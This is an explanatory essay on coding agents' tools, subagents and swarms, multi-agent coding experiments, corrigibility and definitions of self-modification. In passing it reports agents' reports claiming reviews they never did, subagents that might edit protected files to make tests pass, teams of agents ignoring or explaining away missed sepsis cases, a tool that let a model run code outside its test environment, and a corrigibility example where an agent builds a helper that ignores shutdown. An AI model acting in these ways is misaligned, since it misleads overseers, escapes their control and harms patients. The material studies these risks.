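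A list of tools can also grow while the agent works. The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) already allowed a server to notify the harness that its tools had changed. It also recommended, but did not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A later draft lets the set of tools change over time and depend on the caller's authorization. But the set must not change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, so calling one tool can't make another available there. New tools have to come from the server's owner or from a connection to another server. In some harnesses, an agent can also add tools it has written, and a tool can be another agent.

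Even if an agent gains tools during a run, the harness can list every tool it has at any given moment, and the list only needs a timestamp. The same is true of the plug-ins in the payroll program's folder.

A command shell or a code interpreter takes up one line in the tool list, but it lets the AI software run programs that the list doesn't name. A shell is a program that takes a line of text and starts whatever program the text names. An interpreter, such as Python's, carries out instructions it receives as text.

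Suppose the company wants to pay bonuses by a different formula each month, so the developer of the payroll program lets the clerk type one into a settings file. The clerk types `hours * 2`, and the payroll program passes the text to the Python interpreter, which calculates the result. A program is a set of instructions stored as code, so `hours * 2` is a very small program, and `hours * 3` is another. No finite list can include every program that the payroll program can run in this way, because adding `+ 1` to the longest formula on the list produces a valid formula that is longer than any on the list.

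This example involves no AI. The clerk's text doesn't have to be about bonuses, since the interpreter would also carry out an instruction to rename a file if the clerk's account had permission.

The settings file has a maximum size, so the number of possible formulas is finite, but there are far too many to list. The 95 characters on an ordinary English keyboard can form about 3.6 × 10³⁹ different texts of just 20 characters. Most are gibberish, but there are too many to check which ones aren't.

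The same argument applies to an agent with an interpreter, with the model's output in place of the clerk's formula. A shell also lets the agent run any program already on the computer that the user may run, plus any that the agent can download. Starting one of those programs is recruitment. The agent can use the same shell to write and run a new program, which is not recruitment because the program didn't exist beforehand.

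The practical difference is when the text appears. The clerk's formula sits in a file that a manager could read before Friday. The model outputs its command moments before the harness runs it, and the command may depend on a test result from a few seconds earlier. Anybody who wants to know which programs an agent runs has to approve each request as it comes or read the log afterwards. The log can be a finite, exact list of those programs, which nobody could write in advance. Permissions still work, although they don't determine which programs the agent will write. If the operating system denies access to the directors' contracts, none of those programs can open them.

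An agent's list of tools can look limited when it isn't. For example, a tool that edits files and a tool that runs the project's tests together amount to an interpreter, because the agent can write any instructions into a file that the tests then execute. A tool on a remote server can also give the agent a shell on someone else's machine. *Exposed by Design* found 687 tool instances that offered shell commands with no access controls. Anthropic found in its own testing that a tool for fetching any web address could give a model a way to run code outside its test environment, so it switched to a version that fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

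### Scores with and without tools

Chan and colleagues define a tool as a system external to the agent. Under that definition, an exam score obtained with a search engine and a Python interpreter measures the agent and some things outside it. Feng and colleagues use a definition in which an agent is a compound software system, which could just as well include the tools. Whether the tools count as part of the agent can make a large difference to its score.

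Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September, gives results for the model with and without tools. One test, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions that even specialists find hard, covering dozens of subjects. With tools, the model could search the web, fetch pages and run code. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if a review confirmed that the model had retrieved it from such a source. Another test, Chartography, has 100 tasks on unusual charts, such as wind roses and 3D surface plots. With tools, the model could crop the image and work in a small computing environment that had the image file and standard software libraries.

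| Model | Last Exam, no tools | Last Exam, with tools | Chartography, no tools | Chartography, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 29.6% | 83.0% |

Tools added about four points to Fable 5.1's score on the exam and more than doubled its score on the charts, presumably because code can measure where a line crosses an axis, while search engines and interpreters don't help much with questions that need a specialist's reasoning. The gain was smaller still on ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level math problems. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. Over four attempts at each problem, it got five more answers right out of 196 with tools, a difference that could easily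 be luck.

The tools also narrow the gap between the models. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 on the charts by 13 percentage points without them and by about three with them. The gap may shrink partly because scores near the top have less room to differ. But a company choosing between the two for reading charts would care much more about the three-point gap if it planned to give the model the same tools.

A single score with tools is therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the newer Fable 5.2 is better at coding, reasoning and vision. Any of these improvements, or a better set of tools, could raise its score on the charts with tools, and a reader couldn't tell from the score alone which was responsible.

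The 43.6-point difference between the two columns for Fable 5.1 on the charts depends on the model and the tools together. The software libraries would score zero without a model to write code for them, and the payroll program would score zero even with the same libraries installed next to it. Wherever the boundary between the model and the tools is drawn, the points can't be divided between them.

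## Starting new processes and new agents

Every command a coding agent runs through a shell starts at least one new process. Ordinary programs have started processes this way for decades, and some start copies of themselves. An agent can also start other agents, which is newer.

### How one process starts another

On Linux and similar systems, starting a process usually takes two steps. First, an existing process, the parent, calls the function `fork`, and the operating system makes a near-exact copy of the parent, including its memory. This copy is called the child. Both continue from the same line of code, but `fork` returns 0 in the child and the child's ID number in the parent, so the code can tell which process it is running in. The child then typically calls `exec`, which replaces its instructions with those of another program. Windows combines the two steps in one call.

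The child inherits the parent's user account, and therefore its permissions. It also gets the current folder, any files the parent left open for it, and the environment variables, which are short text settings such as the address of the tax service. A parent can take permissions away before the new program starts, but it normally can't grant any that it doesn't have itself. An administrator can, however, mark particular programs, such as the one that changes passwords, to run with higher permissions. After the copy, the parent and child have separate memory, so a change in one doesn't appear in the other.

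When the child ends, the parent can collect its exit code, a small number that is 0 for success. Any other information has to go through a file or a similar channel, which is how the payroll tests' error message reached the harness. If the parent ends first, the child usually keeps running, and Linux assigns the child a new parent, traditionally process number 1, the first to start when the computer boots. Closing a coding agent therefore doesn't always stop a program it left running in the background. To make sure everything stops, an administrator can have Linux keep a process and all its descendants in one group and end the whole group at once.

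### Web servers and worms

The web server nginx has a main process that reads a settings file and starts several worker processes, which answer visitors' requests. The main process typically runs with administrator rights, which it needs to receive traffic on the standard web port. The workers run under an account with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over a worker gains little. If a worker crashes, the main process starts another. Apache, another web server, can add and remove workers as demand changes, up to a default limit of 256 in one common setup.

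A worm is a program that copies itself to other computers without anyone's help. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the best-known early one in November 1988. It got into machines by guessing passwords and through flaws in their mail and user-lookup programs, then started itself on each new machine and repeated the process. If two copies were running on one machine, one of them was supposed to stop. But Morris expected administrators to run fake copies to keep the worm out, so he made about one copy in seven keep running regardless. That proportion was far too high, and machines slowed to a halt running dozens of copies. The worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, by a common but rough estimate.

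So ordinary software can multiply, either up to a fixed limit or with practically no limit. In both examples, a programmer decided beforehand what every copy would do. Anyone who had read the worm's code knew what all 6,000 machines were running, and a web server's workers only do tasks that are in their code.

### What a subagent receives and returns

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* recommends that a main agent start subagents to keep smaller tasks out of its context or to run several analyses at once. Suppose the payroll engineer asks the coding agent to add payslips for three more countries. The model may output a request to the harness's tool for starting subagents, with a few sentences about the job, such as "Find every place where the code assumes US dollars." The harness puts this text into a new context, along with standing instructions and tool descriptions, and runs the usual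 loop on it.

Starting a new agent doesn't require a new process. A harness can keep two contexts in the memory of one process and call the model with each in turn. `fork` gives the child process a copy of everything in the parent's memory, whereas a subagent in Claude Code starts without the conversation so far, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. If the engineer mentioned an hour ago that the Canadian office closes in March, the main agent's model has to include that fact in the task text for the subagent to have it.

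Subagents' permissions vary by product. In Codex, a subagent works on the same files as the main agent and in the same container, an isolated environment on the machine. Anthropic explains that each subagent in Claude Code can have its own tools and permissions, so one that only searches code might have no editing tool. Products also differ in whether the user or the model decides to start a subagent. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found that adding "Use sub-agents" to a request was enough to start them in Claude Code. Its model can also delegate unprompted when a task matches a subagent's description. Codex forbids subagents unless the user allows them.

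When the subagent finishes, its report goes into the main agent's context as a tool result. Cloudflare's *Agents as tools*, a guide for developers, describes a typical arrangement in which the child has its own storage, messages and tools, and the parent's model gets a summary. The payroll subagent might read 40 files, try two searches that fail and report "Dollar signs appear in three files." The main agent's model has no access to the files or the failed searches. If the subagent also found an outdated tax rule but left it out of the report, the main agent would continue as if the rule were fine. In Cloudflare's system, a person who thinks to check can open the child's full record.

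A report can also be wrong about the subagent's own work. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, cite research which found that agents' final reports mention reviews that don't appear in the records of their work.

Cloudflare's system also has rules for a parent that stops early. If the parent restarts while a child is working, it reconnects to the child and by default gives up after two minutes without progress. A child can also run in the background while the parent moves on to other work, but the parent stops it after 24 hours unless the developer sets a different limit. This prevents an abandoned child from running forever, which an orphaned process on Linux can do.

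### How many agents at once

In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model with a stated limit of 100 subagents. Willison quotes a description of its approach as a "self-directed agent swarm paradigm". A swarm is a large group of agents working on one task. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a newer feature in which named agents split a task and coordinate through a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

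Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes a hedge fund's in-house tool that runs between two and more than 100 copies of Claude on one machine. A short text message to the managing agent adds another within seconds, and adding ten takes about as long as adding one. (The essay discloses that the fund has a large stake in Anthropic.)

In a larger group, run by the coding company Cursor, 1,173 different agents edited the same file, though not all at once. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a swarm that a VentureBeat headline put at 10,000 agents. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some are limits and others are totals over a whole run. It also isn't obvious how to count copies.

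The benefit of the extra agents is disputed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that they mostly add speed, because a group can work on many problems at once, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly as the group grows. Naam concedes that the experimental data is limited.

### Cursor's SQLite experiment

Cursor sells coding agents of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in showing that groups of them work. An earlier Cursor swarm built a web browser, which Fortune (2026) judged buggy, incomplete and expensive. In July 2026 the company reported a more careful test, which Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Groups of agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. They had its 835-page manual, but not its source code, its tests, a working copy or internet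 access. Cursor then measured the share of queries that the new database answered correctly, using a test suite of millions of queries that the agents had never been told about.

Each agent was either a planner or a worker that wrote code, never both. Planners split the goal into pieces and handed them to workers or to further planners, so the group grew into a tree whose shape nobody had fixed in advance. Lin suspects that the main benefit is more focused contexts rather than parallel work, since a planner's context doesn't fill up with details and a worker's contains only one narrow job.

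Cursor ran an old and a new version of this system with the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new version had passed 73% to 85% of the tests and the old version 11% to 77%, depending on the models. All four groups under the new version eventually passed every test.

The old version's failures show how agents get in each other's way. With the model Grok 4.5, it produced 68,000 commits (saved sets of changes) in two hours, about 70 times the new version's pace, but in much of this work agents were undoing or duplicating each other's changes. Agents made clashing edits more than 70,000 times before Cursor paused the run. Planners with no information about each other had built three separate SQL packages. In the new version, planners record their decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settles clashing edits. The new version had fewer than a thousand clashes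 in four hours. With another pair of models, both versions passed the full test suite, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

The costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565. The most expensive group used GPT-5.5 for everything, and its workers alone cost $9,373. The cheapest group used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for planning and Cursor's cheaper model, Composer 2.5, for the rest, and its workers cost $411. According to Lin, only a few moments in a large task need the best model, and a cheap model can follow instructions once they are detailed enough.

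The experiment is good evidence that the rules for coordination matter, because both versions used the same models, but it is weak evidence that a group beats one agent. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and another model, Fable 5, on their own, but graded those runs only informally. Cursor had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but dropped it after "runaway spirals" that the company had no time to fix. SQLite's source code has been public for over twenty years, so the models had probably seen it in training even though Cursor withheld it.

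### One agent against many

Lyu and colleagues made the comparison missing from Cursor's experiment by having Codex build whole programs, either alone or with permission to start as many as 20 subagents at once. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo gives the agent a written description of a Python library. ProgramBench also gives it a working copy of the program it must rebuild, which it can run on any input to compare results. In both benchmarks, the agent never sees the tests that determine its score, so it has to judge for itself when the program is finished.

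The main agent was allowed to start subagents and did so in every run, typically starting seven to ten. The scores are the average share of hidden tests passed.

| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
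| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents added about 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, one agent did as well or better. The gains are also uncertain, because two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about seven points on average, and more than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from a single task.

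Groups of agents were faster than single agents only on NL2Repo, where the groups had passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes and the single agents 16.9%. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules written in parallel start passing early, whereas ProgramBench tests the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent has connected the parts.

Cheap subagents did worse than in Cursor's experiment. When the subagents used GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, the groups scored lower than a single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more. The difference may be because Cursor's planners wrote very detailed instructions inside a system built for the purpose.

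The gain was larger for hard tasks on ProgramBench, and Lyu and colleagues found evidence that self-checking, fresh context and modularity contributed to it.

Single agents tended to stop too early. The researchers read 17 single-agent runs by hand, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. One agent that was rebuilding a database tool had never connected to a database. Across 16 hard tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points and its cost by 275%. Telling a single agent to probe the original program first, and to check every recorded behavior before finishing, raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. The median gains were smaller, at 4.9 points from subagents and 1.3 from the instruction.

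A fresh context also had an effect in much longer runs, of up to 20 hours, on three hard tasks. As a conversation grows, an agent can get stuck making small edits to the same code. When a single agent's progress had slowed, the researchers either let it continue or cleared its context every three hours and had it carry on from the code. The cleared sessions were ahead after an hour in all six comparisons, but only one ended clearly higher. In that comparison, the agent with the long conversation spent an hour on syntax highlighting alone, the only unfinished item in its notes. Six hours later it still passed only the same tests.

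Groups of agents also wrote more modular code. On delta, a tool for viewing differences between files, a single agent put all 7,728 lines into one file, while the group wrote 22 files and finished with a clearly higher score, even at equal cost. This evidence is only observational, and delta was the only one of the three tasks where the group clearly led with both models tested.

Dividing the work can also leave gaps. In an additional experiment, a group of agents rebuilt an interpreter for the programming language Lua, with one subagent for each of Lua's nine standard libraries. The group's version failed 76 tests that the single agent's version passed. Of those tests, 69 needed a feature that connected two libraries to the core and that no agent had the job of providing.

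With newer models, the average gain on the 16 hard tasks shrank from 8.8 points to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues think newer single agents check more of their own work. GPT-6.1 Sol did keep working longer before stopping, and the instruction to probe the original program no longer helped it. But the decline is less clear in other results. The median gain on the same tasks rose from 4.9 points to 6.7, then fell to 3.1. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, it rose from 2.0 to 5.6 and then 8.4. With so few runs per task, it seems too early to say that better models make subagents unnecessary.

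A smaller test with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in Claude Code gave similar results. Subagents added 4.7 points on ProgramBench at about three times the cost, and nothing on NL2Repo.

Anthropic reached a compatible conclusion from its customers' projects. Its *Building agents* (2026), published in October, advises companies to fold many of their subagents back into one main agent. Companies often give each team its own subagent, so the system copies the organization chart. In several deployments, a single agent that loads instructions only when it needs them often gave better results than a set of subagents, and was often faster and cheaper. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary, adds that one unnamed customer measured roughly double the speed, and it lists the loss of detail at every handoff among the problems with subagents.

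Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel tasks whose contexts can be discarded afterwards, and for agents whose performance measurably drops as their context fills up. This fits what Lyu and colleagues found about fresh contexts. Anthropic's comparisons are less informative than theirs because outsiders can't check unnamed deployments. But Anthropic charges by the token and subagents use many tokens, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate their drawbacks.

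### Whether a rule reaches the agents that an agent starts

Suppose the payroll engineer tells the coding agent never to edit the tax tables. If the engineer makes the file read-only for the agent's account, the operating system also applies the rule to every process and subagent that works under that account. If the engineer only types the rule into the conversation, a subagent may never receive it. The main agent's model might just tell the subagent to "make the Canadian tests pass", and editing the tax tables could be the quickest way to do that. If the harness can add a file to every context, the engineer can reduce this risk by putting the rule in that file.

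Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more general version of the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down, even though this may interfere with its other goals. They require, among other things, that any subsystems and successors the agent creates also be corrigible. Otherwise, everything the agent had started could keep running after the developers shut it down.

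They show that this is hard to guarantee, even in a simple mathematical model with a shutdown button. One proposal, utility indifference, gives the agent one score, N, for doing its normal job and another, S, for shutting down. It then adds a correction so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press:

score = N, if nobody presses the button

score = S + c, if somebody does

c = (expected N without a press) − (expected S after a press)

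Each action the agent could take has its own correction c, so the expected score of any action is just the expected N without a press, and the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it can build a helper that obeys the button, for an expected N of 9, or one that ignores the button and takes fewer resources to build, for an expected N of 10. The agent builds the one that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues looked at other proposals but found none that met all their requirements.

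Today's coding agents don't maximize a formula like this. Their subagents often use the same weights as the main agent, so they keep whatever the model learned in training. A cheaper model used as a subagent would have been trained differently. But even identical weights may not be enough, according to a November 2026 study of teams in which every agent used the same model.

### Diffusion of responsibility

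Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked a single agent and a team to build the same software and compared how safe the results were. In the main task, the software had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to meet both goals on the test set of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost $108,000, and the business goal allowed only $100,000 for all 100 patients.

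The team had a project manager, who divided the work into eight modules, and eight coders, who couldn't message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only one to five points with two less capable models. More capable models don't always have a bigger gap. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the gap was three points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models.

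The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system on real data, so they less often discovered that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Sticking to an assigned module is usually sensible, but here it meant no agent looked after the whole system.

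Srinivasan and colleagues tested this explanation with a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors. Across all models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than the team. Once the regression accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. This is fairly strong support for the explanation. However, another model labeled these behaviors from the agents' records and could see each run's final result, which could have biased its judgment, although it had to quote evidence for every label. Also, on the news recommender, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

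The study used only Anthropic models, and because the researchers set up the teams, it doesn't show what happens when an agent decides on its own to start others. But it offers some evidence about how to give a team a rule. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. It also didn't reliably help to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw in any module. Making one coder responsible, with the authority to change any file, worked much better, though results varied across models. The most reliable approach also had the manager write a document, before dividing up the work, that set out what the finished system had to do to be safe.

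## What counts as a program modifying itself

A system modifies itself when its own operation causes a lasting change in how it works. An agent that starts a subagent does not modify itself, because the agent works the same way as before. The definition can be hard to apply, because nearly every program changes something as it runs, and it isn't always clear which system's operation caused the change.

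### A counter, a spreadsheet and a spam filter

A program that counts visitors at a museum adds one to a number whenever somebody walks in. After a busy day the number has gone from zero to 4,000, but the instruction is still to add one. The instruction is a rule, and the number is the program's state, which is the information it holds at a given moment.

Whether an edit to a spreadsheet changes a rule or only state depends on whether the program in question is the file or the application that opened it. Suppose one cell multiplies an hourly wage by 40. If the wage rises from $20 to $25, the result rises from $800 to $1,000 and the formula stays the same. If the user edits the formula, a rule changes, but the user made the change. If a macro, a small program stored in the spreadsheet file, rewrites the formula every month, the file changes one of its own rules. The application, however, treats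 the formula as data, so the macro's edit changes only the application's state.

A spam filter that learns is harder to classify. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), Paul Graham describes first trying hand-written rules, which stay the same until a programmer edits them. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. His learning filter used messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail to estimate how strongly each word indicates spam. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. In a later version, described in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, the word "free" had a spam probability of 98% in a subject line but only 65% in the body. These probabilities change as users mark more messages, which changes how the filter treats every later message with those words.

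The filter's code doesn't change, so a strict reader could call its probabilities state, like the museum's number. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, defines a rule more broadly, as any changeable structure that "constrains a class of operations". The probability for "free" qualifies because it affects all future messages containing the word. The museum's number doesn't qualify as long as the program only displays it.

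The line between state and rules depends partly on how somebody describes the program, and Koch's definitions allow for that choice. If the door locks after 5,000 visitors, the visitor count affects who gets in, but most people would still call the count state because the rule "lock at 5,000" was there from the start. The filter's rule "look up the word's probability" was also there from the start, so the probabilities could be called state too.

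### Ordinary programs that change their own code

Programs that overwrite their own instructions are as old as electronic computing. IBM's SSEC computer, demonstrated in January 1948, could alter its instructions as if they were data, though its users rarely did this. Later programmers used the technique to save memory or time. For example, a program might need to open a file only before reading the first record. The programmer could place an instruction that did nothing before the opening step. On the first pass, the program replaced that instruction with a jump past the opening step, so later passes skipped the step without checking whether the file was open.

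Linux still uses nearly the same trick. *Static Keys*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains how the kernel, the core of the operating system, handles optional features such as extra log messages. A five-byte instruction that does nothing marks the place where the optional code would start. To turn the feature on, the kernel overwrites those bytes with a jump. Switching is slow, but a feature that is off barely slows the kernel.

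If the company uses Python 3.11 or later, even the payroll program's instructions change as it runs. Python translates source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for its interpreter. The general instruction for looking up `employee.hours` has to allow for several places where the value might be. *PEP 659* (Shannon, 2021), the design document for this feature, explains that when an instruction has run often enough, the interpreter replaces it with a faster one for the case that keeps occurring. If the inputs stop fitting that case, the interpreter goes back to the general version. Shannon estimated the speedup at roughly 10% to 60%.

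A just-in-time compiler translates parts of a program into machine code while the program runs. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, describes work on one for Python that also rewrites the code to make it faster.

The faulty payroll program returns $900 for the 45-hour week with either the original or the replacement instructions, and the replacements disappear when the process ends. The interpreter makes the replacements, so the payroll program changes its own instructions only if we count the interpreter as part of it.

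Automatic updates make lasting changes to a program. An updater downloads a new version and overwrites the program's files, so the next run uses the new instructions. The program may replace the files itself, but the company's developers wrote the new version.

Some computer viruses change their own code when they copy themselves, to escape detection. A polymorphic virus encrypts most of its code and varies the short routine that decrypts it. A metamorphic virus, such as Simile from 2002, rewrites all its code, including the part that does the rewriting. The new code still does the same thing as the old code.

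In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) puts such viruses at the lowest of three levels. He reserves the word "self-modification" for this level, where the changes bring no improvement. Software at the next level gets better at its task, usually with diminishing returns. At the highest level, recursive self-improvement, software also gets better at improving itself, and Yampolskiy knew of no working example as of 2015. To show the difference, he considers running a program that makes other programs faster on its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain.

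### Software that maintains itself

In *Conscientious Software* (2006), Richard Gabriel and Ron Goldman, two researchers at Sun Microsystems, argued that ordinary software should test itself continually, recover from its own errors and help with its own installation. It should also come with its source code and tests, so that people could change it where they use it.

They borrowed two terms from biology. An allopoietic system makes something other than itself, as the payroll program makes a file of payments. An autopoietic system continually re-creates itself, as a living cell does. Their example of a step toward autopoietic software is garbage collection, which the first implementers of the programming language Lisp invented around 1958. A Lisp program can stop using data without freeing the memory. When memory runs out, separate code finds the unused data and reclaims the space, so the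 main program can stay simple.

Gabriel and Goldman proposed keeping the two kinds of code apart, even writing them in different programming languages, because banking software has to be exact while maintenance code mainly has to keep running. The maintenance code would consist of "epimodules" attached to the working components. An epimodule could run a component's tests, install a new version and undo the installation if the tests failed. If a component used more and more memory, the epimodule could start a fresh copy and shut down the old one.

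With an epimodule, the payroll program could run its 45-hour test every night and return to the last version that passed, but it couldn't correct the overtime rule. Gabriel and Goldman note that this kind of repair limits the damage from a bug but leaves the bug in the code until developers fix it. They admitted that they had little idea what a language for epimodules would look like. They thought no autopoietic software existed apart from parts of operating systems and a few cases such as virus protection.

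They also allow epimodules to run on a different computer, perhaps at the developers' office. It is then unclear whether the payroll program maintains itself or another program maintains it.

### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Koch's framework, published in March 2026, applies to both people and machines. It divides a system's organization into three kinds of things. The functional rules, Φ = {R0, …, Rk}, determine what the system does, from the most local rule, R0, up to general ones that control the others. The modification mechanisms, M, change rules. The evaluation criteria, N, help to select or judge the changes. With W for the relevant state of the outside world, a rule changes like this:

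Rj(t+1) = M(Rj(t), N, W)

The next version of a rule is whatever the mechanism makes of the current version, given the criterion and the state of the world.

A simplified spam filter shows how the formula works. Let R0 be the filter's spam probability for the word "free", which starts at p = 0.65. W is the user's verdict on a message containing the word, written as λ = 1 for spam and λ = 0 for legitimate mail. N is the squared error, ½(λ − p)², and smaller is better. M moves p in the direction that reduces the error, with a step size of 0.1:

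p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1 × (λ − p(t))

If the user marks a message as spam, p rises to 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.685. If the next message with the word is legitimate, p falls to 0.6165. Koch's two standard examples of such an update are the Rescorla–Wagner model of how animals learn associations and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. For this filter, the two give the same equation.

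The framework then distinguishes four regimes by the deepest thing that changes.

| Regime | What changes | Example in the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | nothing in Φ, M or N | It sorts the morning's mail with the current probabilities |
| Local | a low-level rule, R0 | It raises the probability for "free" from 0.65 to 0.685 |
| Structural | a control rule or a mechanism | It cuts its own step size from 0.1 to 0.02 |
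| Evaluative | a criterion, N | It starts to weight errors on legitimate mail five times as heavily |

After the structural change, the same spam message would raise the probability from 0.65 to only 0.657. After the evaluative change, with the original step size, one legitimate message would lower the probability from 0.65 to 0.325 instead of 0.585.

The output alone may not show which regime applies, so Koch suggests testing the system on new tasks. The filter learns new words in the same way as before if only the probabilities have changed, but learns every new word differently if the step size has changed.

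The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is an example of the structural regime. It may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy considers the approach computationally infeasible.

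Koch finds no uncontroversial AI example of the evaluative regime. AI companies change the criteria they train models on, but people make those changes. Software could change its own criterion, but it would need another criterion to determine whether the new one is better. Suppose the filter tried several weights for errors on legitimate mail and kept the one that led to the fewest complaints. The number of complaints would then be the underlying criterion, and it would not have changed.

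### Whether the system represents what it changes

Changes also differ in whether the system represents what it changes. Koch calls a change reflexive if a representation of the rule or mechanism being changed helps cause it, and blind otherwise. The filter's update is blind because one line of arithmetic adjusts the probability and nothing in the filter describes how it learns. A person who notices that her way of studying isn't working and picks another makes a reflexive change.

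Depth and reflexivity vary independently. A system could change its learning mechanism without using any description of itself, or hold a detailed description of itself that never affects what it does. A coding agent that reads its own instruction file and edits a line because of the line's content seems to make a reflexive change to that file, but that doesn't imply that the agent has any representation of its weights.

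Koch also distinguishes what a system represents about itself from what outsiders can find out about it. Even if an engineer can read and change every weight in a model, that isn't evidence that the model represents those weights. Koch suggests that people and AI systems may have opposite blind spots. People can often describe their goals but not how their neurons work, while an AI system may not represent its own workings, even though engineers can often inspect them. This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no new experiments.

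### The argument for stating a boundary

Koch's central claim is that nobody can say whether a system modifies itself without first saying what the system includes. The argument has three premises:

1. A change in a system's state or output isn't enough. Its rules, mechanisms or criteria have to change.
2. A system modifies itself only if its own functioning produces the change, rather than an outside intervention alone.
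3. Whether the mechanism that makes the change is inside or outside the system depends on where somebody draws the boundary.

Model training is the clearest application. An optimizer, the program that carries out gradient descent, adjusts the model's weights. If the boundary contains only the model, the change came from outside, so the model hasn't modified itself. If the boundary also contains the optimizer, the combined system may have modified itself, though only in the local regime, because the optimizer and the criterion stayed the same. Koch adds that the boundary should include whatever starts the training.

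The payroll repair works the same way. The coding agent changed the payroll program from outside, without changing its own rules. But the agent and the payroll program together form a system that changed one of its own rules.

One objection to widening the system's boundary is that any change could then count as self-modification, so the term would exclude nothing. For example, when an engineer fixes a bug in a payroll program by hand, the engineer and the program together would count as a system that modifies itself.

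Koch replies that widening the boundary "changes the object of analysis" and doesn't show that the original part modifies itself any more strongly. The engineer and the program may jointly modify themselves, but it doesn't follow that the program alone does. Koch also insists that a writer may not switch boundaries from one example to the next without saying so.

I think this answers only half of the objection.

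Stating the boundary of the system keeps people from saying that a model improves itself when the model, its training software and a hundred researchers jointly improve it. But trivial claims of self-modification remain true if the boundary is wide enough. One remedy is to ask for the smallest boundary under which a claim holds. When Python's interpreter replaces a payroll program's instructions with faster ones, that boundary contains the program and the interpreter. When an engineer fixes a bug by hand, it includes the engineer, which shows that the change is ordinary programming.

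Yampolskiy is stricter than Koch about groups that mix people and software. People already use steadily better software to build better AI, which Yampolskiy calls "indirect" improvement. He says this isn't really self-improvement because the scientists themselves aren't enhanced. Koch's definition doesn't require the scientists to change, because a system can modify itself by changing only one part.

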